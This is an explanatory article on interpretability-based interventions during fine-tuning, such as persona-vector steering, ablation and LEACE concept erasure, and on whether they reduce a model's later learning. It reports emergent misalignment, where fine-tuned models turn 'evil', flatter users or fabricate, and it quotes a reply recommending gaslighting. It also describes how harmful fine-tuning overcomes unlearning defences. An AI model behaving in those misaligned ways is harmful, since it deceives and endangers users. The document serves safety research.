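# How interpretability-based interventions during training affect a model's ability to adapt

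## Concepts inside a language model and how training changes them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. One of its main findings is that many concepts, such as "Spanish", "refusal" and "evil", correspond to directions in the space of numbers that a language model computes as it processes and generates text. Researchers first used these directions to monitor and steer finished models. They now also block, add or delete them during training, usually so that the model learns a wanted skill without picking up an unwanted trait. This could also make the model worse at learning, since the wanted skill may need the same direction. The seriousness of this risk depends on what a concept direction is and how training changes it.

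### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, which each layer of the model updates in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Each layer of a language model computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as this sum, the per-token activation at each layer's output. Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays in the sum for later layers to use. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers read them out. This makes a single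 direction a plausible target for intervention, because erasing it at one layer hides its content from later layers, although one of those layers could still compute the concept again and write it back.

### Two ways to find a concept direction

The simpler method is the difference of means. Researchers collect text in which the model expresses a concept and text in which it expresses the opposite, record the activations at some layer $\ell$, average each set, and subtract:

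$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,+} - \bar h_\ell^{\,-}$$

When the concept is a character trait, the result is a persona vector. To get one for "evil", Moskvoretskii and colleagues told a model to behave cruelly in some runs and harmlessly in others, combining 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction. A typical evil reply to a question about a neighbour's lost wallet was to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A second model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the averages included only replies that passed both checks.

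The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter, and keeps what differs, which may include tone or vocabulary as well as the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting the same persona all gave usable vectors, but that each brought out a different facet of it. To test whether a direction is related to behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of the work that introduced the method, reports that the model began to talk about unethical acts, flatter the user or make up information, depending on which of three trait vectors was added.

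A sparse autoencoder does not need a concept named in advance. It starts from the problem of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

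$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero, so $f(x)$ is a long list of mostly zeros. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate concept direction. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. For a model of 1.7 billion parameters, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 entries, with a target of 80 or 160 active entries per token.

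The columns come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by intervening along it and watching the output, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains. A bigger dictionary is not always better. On the outputs of attention layers, He and colleagues found the 65,000-entry version less stable at recovering the model's performance, and they suspect that it splits one feature into several narrower, less consistent ones. If so, blocking one column may block only part of a concept.

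### Erasing a direction and adding one

Most interventions on activations build on two operations. Projection ablation sets an activation's component along a concept direction to zero. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

The activation $h = (5, 5, 2)$ has a component of $h\cdot v = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7$ along the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Subtracting $7v = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$ leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$, whose component along $v$ is zero.

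Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

With $a = 2$, the same activation becomes $(6.2, 6.6, 2)$, and its component along $v$ rises from 7 to 9. A negative $a$ lowers that component.

Ablation removes information that steering preserves. A second activation, $(8, 9, 2)$, has a component of 12 along $v$, and ablation turns it into $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$ as well, so the difference between the two activations is no longer available to later layers. Steering shifts both activations by the same amount, so they still differ along $v$ and information about the concept remains available.

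Strengths are hard to compare across studies because the same coefficient may produce a large change in one and a small change in another. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) adds the raw difference of means, multiplied by 2 in most runs, at one layer and every token. Moskvoretskii and colleagues shrink the vector to length 1, then scale it to a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

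### What a training step does to an activation

Training begins with a loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights, the model's adjustable parameters, slightly in the opposite direction. For one weight matrix $W$ and a small step size $\eta$, the step is $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\partial L/\partial W$. Grant and colleagues point out that this step changes activations only by changing the weights that produce them.

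A single layer shows how. Let it compute $h = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. Then $\partial L/\partial W = g\,x^{\top}$, and after one step the same input produces

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \eta\,\|x\|^2 g$$

The activation has moved in the direction opposite to its gradient. If that movement has a positive component along the "evil" direction, the step has made the model a little more evil on this input. The activation for a different input $x'$ also moves along the same line, by $-\eta\,(x\cdot x')\,g$, so the amount depends on how similar the two inputs are. The formula is only a guide, because training a real model changes many layers at once in response to many examples, but it shows why training on one kind of text can also affect how the model responds to others.

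Grant and colleagues measured the displacement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained on malicious answers to ordinary questions. In one example, a user asks how to help somebody become more open to other perspectives, and the reply recommends gaslighting and isolation. Training without any defence moved the model's activations 5.7 units further along the "evil" persona vector, and a judge model rated the trained model's answers to new questions at about 92 out of 100 for evil.

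Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on such question-and-answer pairs. It raises the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it.

Many experiments fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to reduce the resources that fine-tuning needs. The method freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin matrices at rank 64 have about 524,000 in total, or 3 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For the largest version of GPT-3, LoRA cut the size of a saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Grant and colleagues used rank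 64 on all linear layers, which is more than enough to represent a shift along one direction.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts instead of copying a given answer. A reward function scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. Intervening on activations during this process can therefore change which attempts the model learns from. If the intervention prevents every good attempt, the update has no good attempts to make more likely.

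The directions mostly form during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four personas through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The persona directions could steer the model within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The earliest directions only roughly matched the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction), yet directions from early pretraining still steered the finished assistant after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

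Fine-tuning may therefore work partly by strengthening or weakening existing directions. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) measured this for one skill, answering from a supplied text. On 137 test items, the base model followed the text 46.7 per cent of the time. Steering the model along a direction it already had raised the figure to 58.4 per cent, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised it to 75.9 per cent. Steering, which applies a constant push along one direction, thus recovered only 40 per cent of the gain from training.

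### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) describes the standard example, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. A model fine-tuned to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contains hidden vulnerabilities also suggests self-harm when a user asks an everyday lifestyle question.

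*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) surveys earlier work in which training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports had a similar effect. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter can be enough to produce it. Anthropic trained models on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and the models became evil, flattering and prone to fabrication. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent.

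One proposed explanation, which Kaczér and colleagues report from earlier work, is that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in a single domain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in partly the same directions on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. It describes the resulting misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" because it varies a good deal between evaluation questions. These findings are consistent with a shared direction, but the overlap does not prove that this direction causes the misalignment.

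This test case is useful for studying training-time interventions because the model learns both a narrow lesson and a broad one from the same data. An experimenter can block the broad lesson and then check whether the model still learned the narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues score every method this way, and also check whether the model still learns harmless tasks and writes coherently.

### MMLU, the usual check for damage

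Researchers often use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to check whether an intervention has harmed a model's general abilities. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One easy question is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25 per cent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that experts would score about 89.8 per cent.

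*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49 per cent of the test's questions contain errors. The same bad questions affect both scores in a before-and-after comparison of one model, so the errors matter less there than in a ranking of different models.

A more serious limit is that Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining. Anthropic uses this score to support its claim that preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's direction during training, reduces capability little or not at all. But a fine-tuning run that taught a model nothing would leave its MMLU score intact. A stable score is evidence that old knowledge survived, but little evidence that the model could still learn. It may also miss changes in behavior. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests whether a model's readiness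 to refuse harmful requests shifts at settings where its MMLU score shows no problem.

### Where an intervention can act

Developers can intervene at five points:

- The forward pass, which is the computation from input to output. Projection ablation and steering act here, and they change the gradient as well, because the loss now depends on the altered activations. In preference training there is a further choice of which answer to steer, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports better results from steering the rejected answer than the preferred one.
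- The gradient. Gradient projection deletes the gradient's component along a concept direction and leaves the forward pass as it was.
- The reward, in reinforcement learning. Developers can, for instance, subtract a penalty whenever activations move along an unwanted direction.
- The data. Anthropic used persona vectors to flag training examples likely to induce a trait, and Kaczér and colleagues mixed in safe examples. Inoculation prompting adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training and drops it at use.
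- The finished weights. Replacing every matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream with $(I - vv^{\top})W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, keeps those matrices from writing along $v$. Any later training starts from the edited model, and can write the direction back.

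## What adaptability means and why suppression might reduce it

Papers on training-time interventions often report that a method caused no loss of capability. That claim can refer to at least five different things, and an intervention can preserve one while damaging another.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on Portuguese customer-support transcripts in which the staff flatter the customers. The company wants the support skill without the flattery, so it intervenes on the flattery direction during training. It could then check any of the following:

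- Learning the target task: whether the model handles support requests as well as it would after ordinary training.
- Learning harmless behaviour in the same data: whether the model picks up the staff's way of laying out a reply, which nobody wanted to suppress.
- Keeping existing abilities: whether the model can still do algebra and write Python.
- Learning new tasks afterwards: whether the company can teach the model to sort contracts next year, with the intervention long over, as easily as it could have done otherwise.
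- Relearning what the intervention suppressed: how quickly the flattery returns if somebody trains the model on flattering text again.

Slow relearning of the flattery is a success, whereas slow learning of anything else is a cost.

Grant and colleagues directly measured how much these defences suppress harmless behaviour. They rewrote every answer in their "evil" training data in capital letters, so a perfectly selective defence would yield a model that wrote in capitals and was no more evil than before. After ordinary training, 99.4 per cent of the model's output was in capitals, compared with 50.8 per cent with preventative steering and 54.8 per cent with inoculation prompting. Those last two figures don't show how much the methods would normally suppress, because Grant and colleagues chose the strengths to keep about half of the capitals. More worryingly, stronger settings that stopped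 nearly all of the evil also blocked the capitals.

An unchanged MMLU score would not rule out a loss of this kind, because MMLU tests only one of the five items on the list, existing abilities.

A model's current scores are not a reliable sign of how well it will learn later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) compares models pretrained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long training run, the default value of 0.1 gave a lower loss at the end of pretraining than 0.3 did. But after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks, the model pretrained with 0.3 did better on average.

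In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested stability and trainability separately. Their method trains a model until its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. They required the model to keep its scores on ordinary tasks ("stability") and to learn harmless tasks about as well, and in about as many steps, as an undefended model ("trainability"). Its MMLU score moved from 0.46 to 0.45, which they counted as evidence of stability. They tested trainability by fine-tuning the model further.

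### Retained gain

When a model learns something under an intervention, the natural question is how much of the usual improvement it still makes. Retained gain expresses this as a fraction:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{score with intervention} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score without intervention} - \text{score before training}}$$

If a model scores 10 before training, 90 after ordinary training and 70 after training with an intervention, ordinary training added 80 points and training with the intervention added 60. The retained gain is therefore 60/80, or 75 per cent. The ratio of the final scores, 70/90, is similar, at 78 per cent. If the model had started at 60, that ratio would be the same, but the retained gain would be only 10/30, or 33 per cent.

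The starting score made a large difference in one experiment by Kaczér and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 66.33 to 90.66 per cent with ordinary training, but ended at 66.00 per cent with preventative steering. The steered model's final score was 73 per cent of the ordinary one, but its retained gain was about −1 per cent because it made no progress. Retained gain can also exceed 100 per cent. When Kaczér and colleagues taught a model to answer questions in Faroese, its score rose from zero to 41.6 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 48.8 per cent with steering, a retained gain of 117 per cent.

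The measure is meaningless when ordinary training brings no improvement. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, for example, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on algebra exercises with the usual symbols from 40.82 to 37.00. The result also depends on when training stops. An intervention that only slows learning will show a low retained gain early on and one near 100 per cent later, so one measurement is not enough to tell a delay from a permanent limit.

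### Loss of plasticity

Researchers in continual learning train one network on a long series of tasks. They call a gradual decline in the network's ability to learn anything new "loss of plasticity". This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its old skills. A network could in principle remember everything it had learned and still struggle to learn new tasks.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the effect with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 classes to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Their networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a far simpler model. In related experiments, many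 of the network's units became almost inactive. Randomly resetting a few little-used units during training prevented the decline.

Language models show a milder version. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-style models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the main model never saw, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell. Training on other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. Three smaller models also declined when trained on the languages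 mixed together, so abrupt changes of task cannot be the whole cause. The models often developed larger weights, inactive units and abnormal attention patterns, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

The onset followed a rough power law. Let $T$ be how many 5-billion-token blocks a model trains on before the decline begins, and $P$ its parameter count, leaving out the embedding table. Then

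$$T \approx 0.000013 \times P^{0.8269}$$

For a model of 1 billion parameters, this gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates to a model three times the size of the largest one tested, although Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that it fits earlier findings on models of that size.

Fine-tuning runs in the interpretability experiments are far smaller than those in continual-learning studies. Kaczér and colleagues trained on 5,400 examples per run. Runs this short are unlikely to damage plasticity through their length, so an intervention that damaged it would have to do so in some other way. The test used in continual learning still applies. Researchers can end the intervention, train a copy of the model on something new, and compare it with a copy that never had the intervention.

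### Learning after an intervention has ended

No published study appears to have run this test on a language model after blocking, adding or deleting a single concept direction during its training. The closest evidence comes from interventions on whole categories of text or bodies of facts.

After applying their noise method to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned it on five tasks that involve turning structured data into sentences. On one task, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in the undefended model and from 0.20 to 0.83 in the defended one. On the other four, the two models' final scores differed by at most 0.01. This is good evidence that the method did not cause a general loss of plasticity. But writing a sentence from a table requires little knowledge of harm, so these tasks could not show whether the model had become worse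 at learning material similar to what was removed. Nor could the final scores show whether the defended model learned more slowly at first.

Other evidence comes from unlearning, which removes chosen facts from a finished model. The usual checks are whether the model keeps its present abilities and whether it resists relearning the removed facts. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out that a model which barely responds to any training will pass both. They trace the problem partly to how a defence protects the knowledge it is supposed to leave alone. Some defences simulate a relearning attack and train the model to withstand it. If such a defence also tries to keep the model's other predictions where they were before the simulated attack, it penalises ordinary learning as if it were damage.

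A short calculation shows when this hurts. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of a new task's loss, and let $c$ be the cosine between it and the gradient of the penalty that protects other knowledge. A small training step of length $\epsilon$ on that penalty changes the new task's loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{task}} \approx -\epsilon\,\|g_{\text{task}}\|\,c$$

If $c$ is negative, the step makes the new task's loss worse. Li and colleagues found that $c$ stayed negative throughout the defence of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They then applied the same simulated attack to an undefended copy and used that copy as the new reference for the defended model to match. This cancelled out the ordinary learning common to both models, and $c$ moved close to zero.

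Their full method also chooses between versions of the model by giving each a short trial on new tasks. Compared with plain unlearning, it reduced relearning by about 30 points on average when later training included some of the deleted facts, and by 9.9 points when that training was harmless. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. With the old point of comparison, relearning was similarly low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of plain unlearning, a difference that measuring only relearning would have missed.

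*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes plasticity in unlearning as previously unexplored. It studies a series of deletions from one model with no new learning in between, so it does not fill the gap for concept directions either.

The design of *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) could be adapted to do so. In one of its experiments, copies of a model go through an initial exposure phase, keep only their weights, and then learn a task that shares as little as possible with the first. The new task has three answer options instead of two, a different prompt format and different answer tokens. The score is the average performance over the first eight updates minus the performance before training, so a slow start would lower it. A study of suppression would also need a second new task that plausibly draws on the suppressed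 concept.

### The argument that suppression narrows learning

With no direct measurement available, the case for expecting harm rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Tasks share features, so a direction that serves one behaviour also serves others.
2. The new task needs the suppressed feature, or one entangled with it.
3. Training cannot cheaply build a substitute.

If all three hold, suppressing a feature reduces the range of things the model can readily learn.

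Superposition makes shared features plausible, since a network whose features have overlapping directions cannot keep them entirely separate. Zhang and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in partly the same directions on unrelated prompts, which is consistent with sharing. But a direction can be active during a task without contributing to the answer. For example, a question about the date of a massacre may well activate an "evil" direction, but the model might give the right date without it. To show that a task depends on a direction, researchers would have to block the direction and see whether the model still learns the task.

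The main objection to the premise about need is that one direction is a very small part of the activation space. Blocking one direction in Qwen2.5-7B leaves 3,583 of 3,584 dimensions. Two random directions are almost perpendicular, with an average squared cosine of 1/3,584, so projection ablation along one removes on average about 0.03 per cent of the other's squared length. This seems to me a strong objection for tasks unrelated to the concept.

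This argument is much weaker for related tasks, because related features do not point in random directions. A feature whose cosine similarity with the blocked direction is 0.6 loses 36 per cent of its squared length, however many dimensions the space has. Some tasks also need the blocked concept itself. For example, a model learning to detect threats or write convincing villains presumably needs some representation of malice.

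The lost capitals in Grant and colleagues' experiment are harder to explain, because capital letters have no obvious connection with evil. The persona vector may be entangled with features of style. But Grant and colleagues also found that the change in the gradient along the "evil" direction accounts for only part of steering's effect, so the capitals may have disappeared for a different reason.

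Evidence from unlearning counts against the premise that substitutes take a lot of training to learn. *CTRAP* (2025) argues that harmful fine-tuning need not use the pathways that unlearning targeted, because a model can apply its general abilities to the pattern in the new data. In its experiments, models that had undergone unlearning began with a higher loss on harmful examples, but after 400 steps they were about as harmful as undefended models. Relearning can be even faster. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), a model regained nearly all of its performance on a test of hazardous biology within 200 training steps. If useful skills recover in the same way, suppression may do little more than delay them.

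This reply is weaker for short fine-tuning runs, because a few hundred steps may be most of the run, and then a delay is as bad as a failure. Also, in both studies the intervention ended before retraining began. A block that stays in place throughout training is harder to overcome, because the model cannot restore the old direction and has to find a solution that doesn't use it.

### The dilemma for suppression

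If training can easily find another way to a useful skill when an intervention blocks the usual one, it can probably find another way to the unwanted trait too. Developers therefore face a dilemma. An intervention that training cannot get around may also prevent the model from learning things it should learn, but if training can get around it, the model may still acquire the trait.

Both problems appear in Grant and colleagues' results. Preventative steering only reduced the "evil" score from 91.9 to 37.5 at the strength that preserved about half of the capitals. Stronger steering prevented nearly all of the evil but also blocked the capitals.

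The dilemma does not always hold, because it assumes that the wanted and unwanted behaviour depend on the same features. It is also weaker when two solutions fit the data equally well, since an intervention then only has to outweigh training's preference for one of them. Rosati and colleagues came closer to blocking harmful learning while preserving useful learning. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples raised their undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.47, but the defended model's only to 0.08, and the defended model still learned harmless tasks normally. However, the defence could fail against harmful questions from a different dataset, and against attacks with higher learning rates and more data.

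## Removing a concept versus editing its associations

Suppressing a feature does the most damage when wanted and unwanted behaviour both depend on it. In that case, it matters whether an intervention removes the feature or only changes one of its connections. Suppose a hiring model favours men. Its developers could erase all its information about gender, or cut only the link from gender to the hiring score. If they cut only the link, the model can still learn to work out whom "she" refers to, which requires information about gender.

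Concept removal makes a concept unavailable to all of the model's later computation. Let $Z$ be the value of the concept, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Removal is complete if the activations at the edited layer and every later layer are statistically independent of $Z$, so no function of them predicts $Z$ better than a constant guess.

Association editing changes what activates a concept or what the concept causes, but leaves the concept readable from the model's activations. For example, developers could stop the word "nurse" from activating "female" while "she" still does. Or they could stop "female" from lowering a hiring score while still letting the model use the concept to choose pronouns. Researchers can distinguish removal from association editing by training a new classifier on the edited model's activations. If the classifier recovers the concept, the intervention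 did not remove it.

### Removal against a linear reader

Full independence is hard to achieve, because it has to hold against every possible function. Researchers usually settle for a weaker condition, that no linear classifier can recover the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, who introduced an eraser of this kind in *LEACE* (2023), call the condition linear guardedness. They prove that it holds exactly when the mean activation is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently when the activations have zero covariance with it:

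$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid Z=0] \iff \mathrm{Cov}(h, Z) = 0$$

A linear score's average over a group depends only on that group's mean activation, so if men and women have the same mean, every linear score has the same average for both. With a convex loss, replacing each score with that average never increases the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier.

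LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) reaches this condition in closed form, using only means and covariances. For an activation $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it computes

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. $P$ picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. For a concept with two values, $P$ covers a single direction. LEACE changes the activations least in mean square of all linear maps that achieve guardedness.

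For a two-valued concept, projection ablation along a difference-of-means vector also achieves linear guardedness on the data used to compute the means, though it usually moves the activations further than LEACE does. Neither method's guarantee extends to the next layer, which is nonlinear and may make remaining information about the concept readable by a linear classifier.

### Gender and profession in a two-number activation

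Suppose an activation has only two components, $g$ for gender and $p$ for profession. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.6 because the training text associates some professions with men.

Setting $g$ to zero leaves $(0, p)$. Profession is intact, but gender is still partly predictable from it. The best linear guess of gender is $0.6p$, which explains $0.6^2$, or 36 per cent, of the variance.

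To erase all linear information about gender, LEACE has to change $p$ as well:

$$(g, p) \;\to\; (0,\; p - 0.6g)$$

The remaining component has zero covariance with $g$, since $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Its variance is $1 - 2(0.6)(0.6) + 0.36 = 0.64$, so the erasure also removes 36 per cent of the variance of $p$.

An association edit would leave the activation unchanged. If a layer computes a hiring score $s = 0.5g + p$, developers can change the weight on $g$ from 0.5 to zero, so the score becomes $s = p$. A later layer that resolves pronouns can still use $g$.

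The table shows how much of the variance in each component a newly fitted linear reader could explain after each intervention.

| Intervention | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Set $g$ to zero | 36% | 100% |
| LEACE | 0% | 64% |
| Cut the weight from $g$ to the score | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over everybody, the profession component after erasure reveals nothing about gender, but LEACE has the odd side effect that anyone who knows a person's true profession can work out that person's gender exactly from the new component. For example, among people with the same profession value, $p = 1$, the new component is 0.4 for someone with $g = 1$ and 1.6 for someone with $g = -1$.

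### What happens if training continues

Further training also affects the two interventions differently. Suppose the developers set the weight from gender to the hiring score to zero, then continue training on the old hiring decisions, which follow $0.5g + p$. If the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient for that weight is $-0.5$, so training starts to restore it.

The developers could hold that weight at zero. Training would then raise the weight on profession from 1 to 1.3, because profession is a partial substitute for gender. The edit had cut the score's covariance with gender from 1.1 to 0.6, and the larger weight on profession would bring it back up to 0.78, recovering 36 per cent of what the edit removed.

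LEACE prevents this as long as it stays in place. The score can use only $p - 0.6g$, which has zero covariance with gender no matter how training weights it. But the model also can't learn to use $g$ at this layer for a pronoun task that needs it, because a weight on a component that is always zero receives no gradient. Removal is therefore harder to get around than association editing, but it also blocks every other use of the concept.

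### What removal costs in practice

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final activations of BERT, an older language model, on a set of short biographies. The accuracy of a linear classifier predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness allows this because it equalises men's and women's average scores across the whole population, not within each profession.

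Erasure did far more damage when the model used the concept everywhere. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each layer's eraser to activations that had already been scrubbed at the earlier layers. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get from guessing tokens by their frequency alone. They did not retrain the models, so the figures measure how much the models relied on the concept, not whether they could have learned to manage without it.

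A medical experiment comes closer to testing learning, because it trains new classifiers on activations after the erasure. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) took activations from a vision model for 19,237 chest radiographs. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and about 11 per cent of those without.

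AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. A linear classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original activations and 0.731 after LEACE. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. If we take 0.5 as the score before training, the linear classifier retained 57 per cent of its gain after LEACE, and the network retained 95 per cent.

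The same flexibility helped the network find the chest tube. Among images with the same diagnosis, the strongest attack still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees, and would have made the removal look complete if it had been the only test.

He and colleagues also found that treated collapsed lungs became harder for the linear classifier to detect than untreated ones. The erasure in effect lowers the scores of images with tubes so that their average matches that of images without tubes. It lowers the score of the person with $g = 1$ and $p = 1$ in the worked example in the same way.

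### Can removal hit the wrong target?

Many removal methods first train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept and then erase whatever direction the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail to remove the concept and can destroy useful features. They prove that a gender probe trained to separate the classes by the widest margin may also use profession, even when gender features alone would give it perfect accuracy. This happens when profession helps with the examples closest to the boundary.

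Suppose the probe's direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Projecting it out changes the activation $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.12, 0.16)$ and $(-1, 1)$ to $(-0.84, 1.12)$. Both people had a profession value of 1, so a classifier reading only that value would have treated them alike. Their profession values are now 0.16 and 1.12, so trying to remove gender has introduced a gender bias.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. They began with classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a good removal method should not have changed their predictions. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation they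 tried between the concept and the task, but not when there was no correlation.

They also tested adversarial training, which intervenes during training itself. The network learns the main task while also learning to make a probe fail. On the contradiction task, this reduced reliance on negation words, but substantial reliance remained. On two sets of Twitter messages, it made no significant difference. Adversarial training also caused a classifier that did not use the concept to start using it. This is direct evidence that trying to suppress a concept can teach a model to depend on it, although it comes from small classifiers, not modern chat models.

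Part of the criticism does not apply to LEACE, which uses no probe and needs only one step. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT by deleting 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left some of the information readable. But part of the criticism still applies. In the worked example, a classifier that reads only $p$ does not use gender, but after LEACE it receives $p - 0.6g$, so its output depends on gender and it fails the test that Kumar and colleagues propose.

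Another approach is to protect the useful information explicitly. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) introduce SPLICE, which removes the activations' covariance with the concept while keeping their covariance with a chosen task exactly the same. They applied it to the last layer of Llama models and measured what influenced the models' choice between "he" and "she". Some profession words, such as "plumber", carry a gender stereotype, while others, such as "waitress", state a gender.

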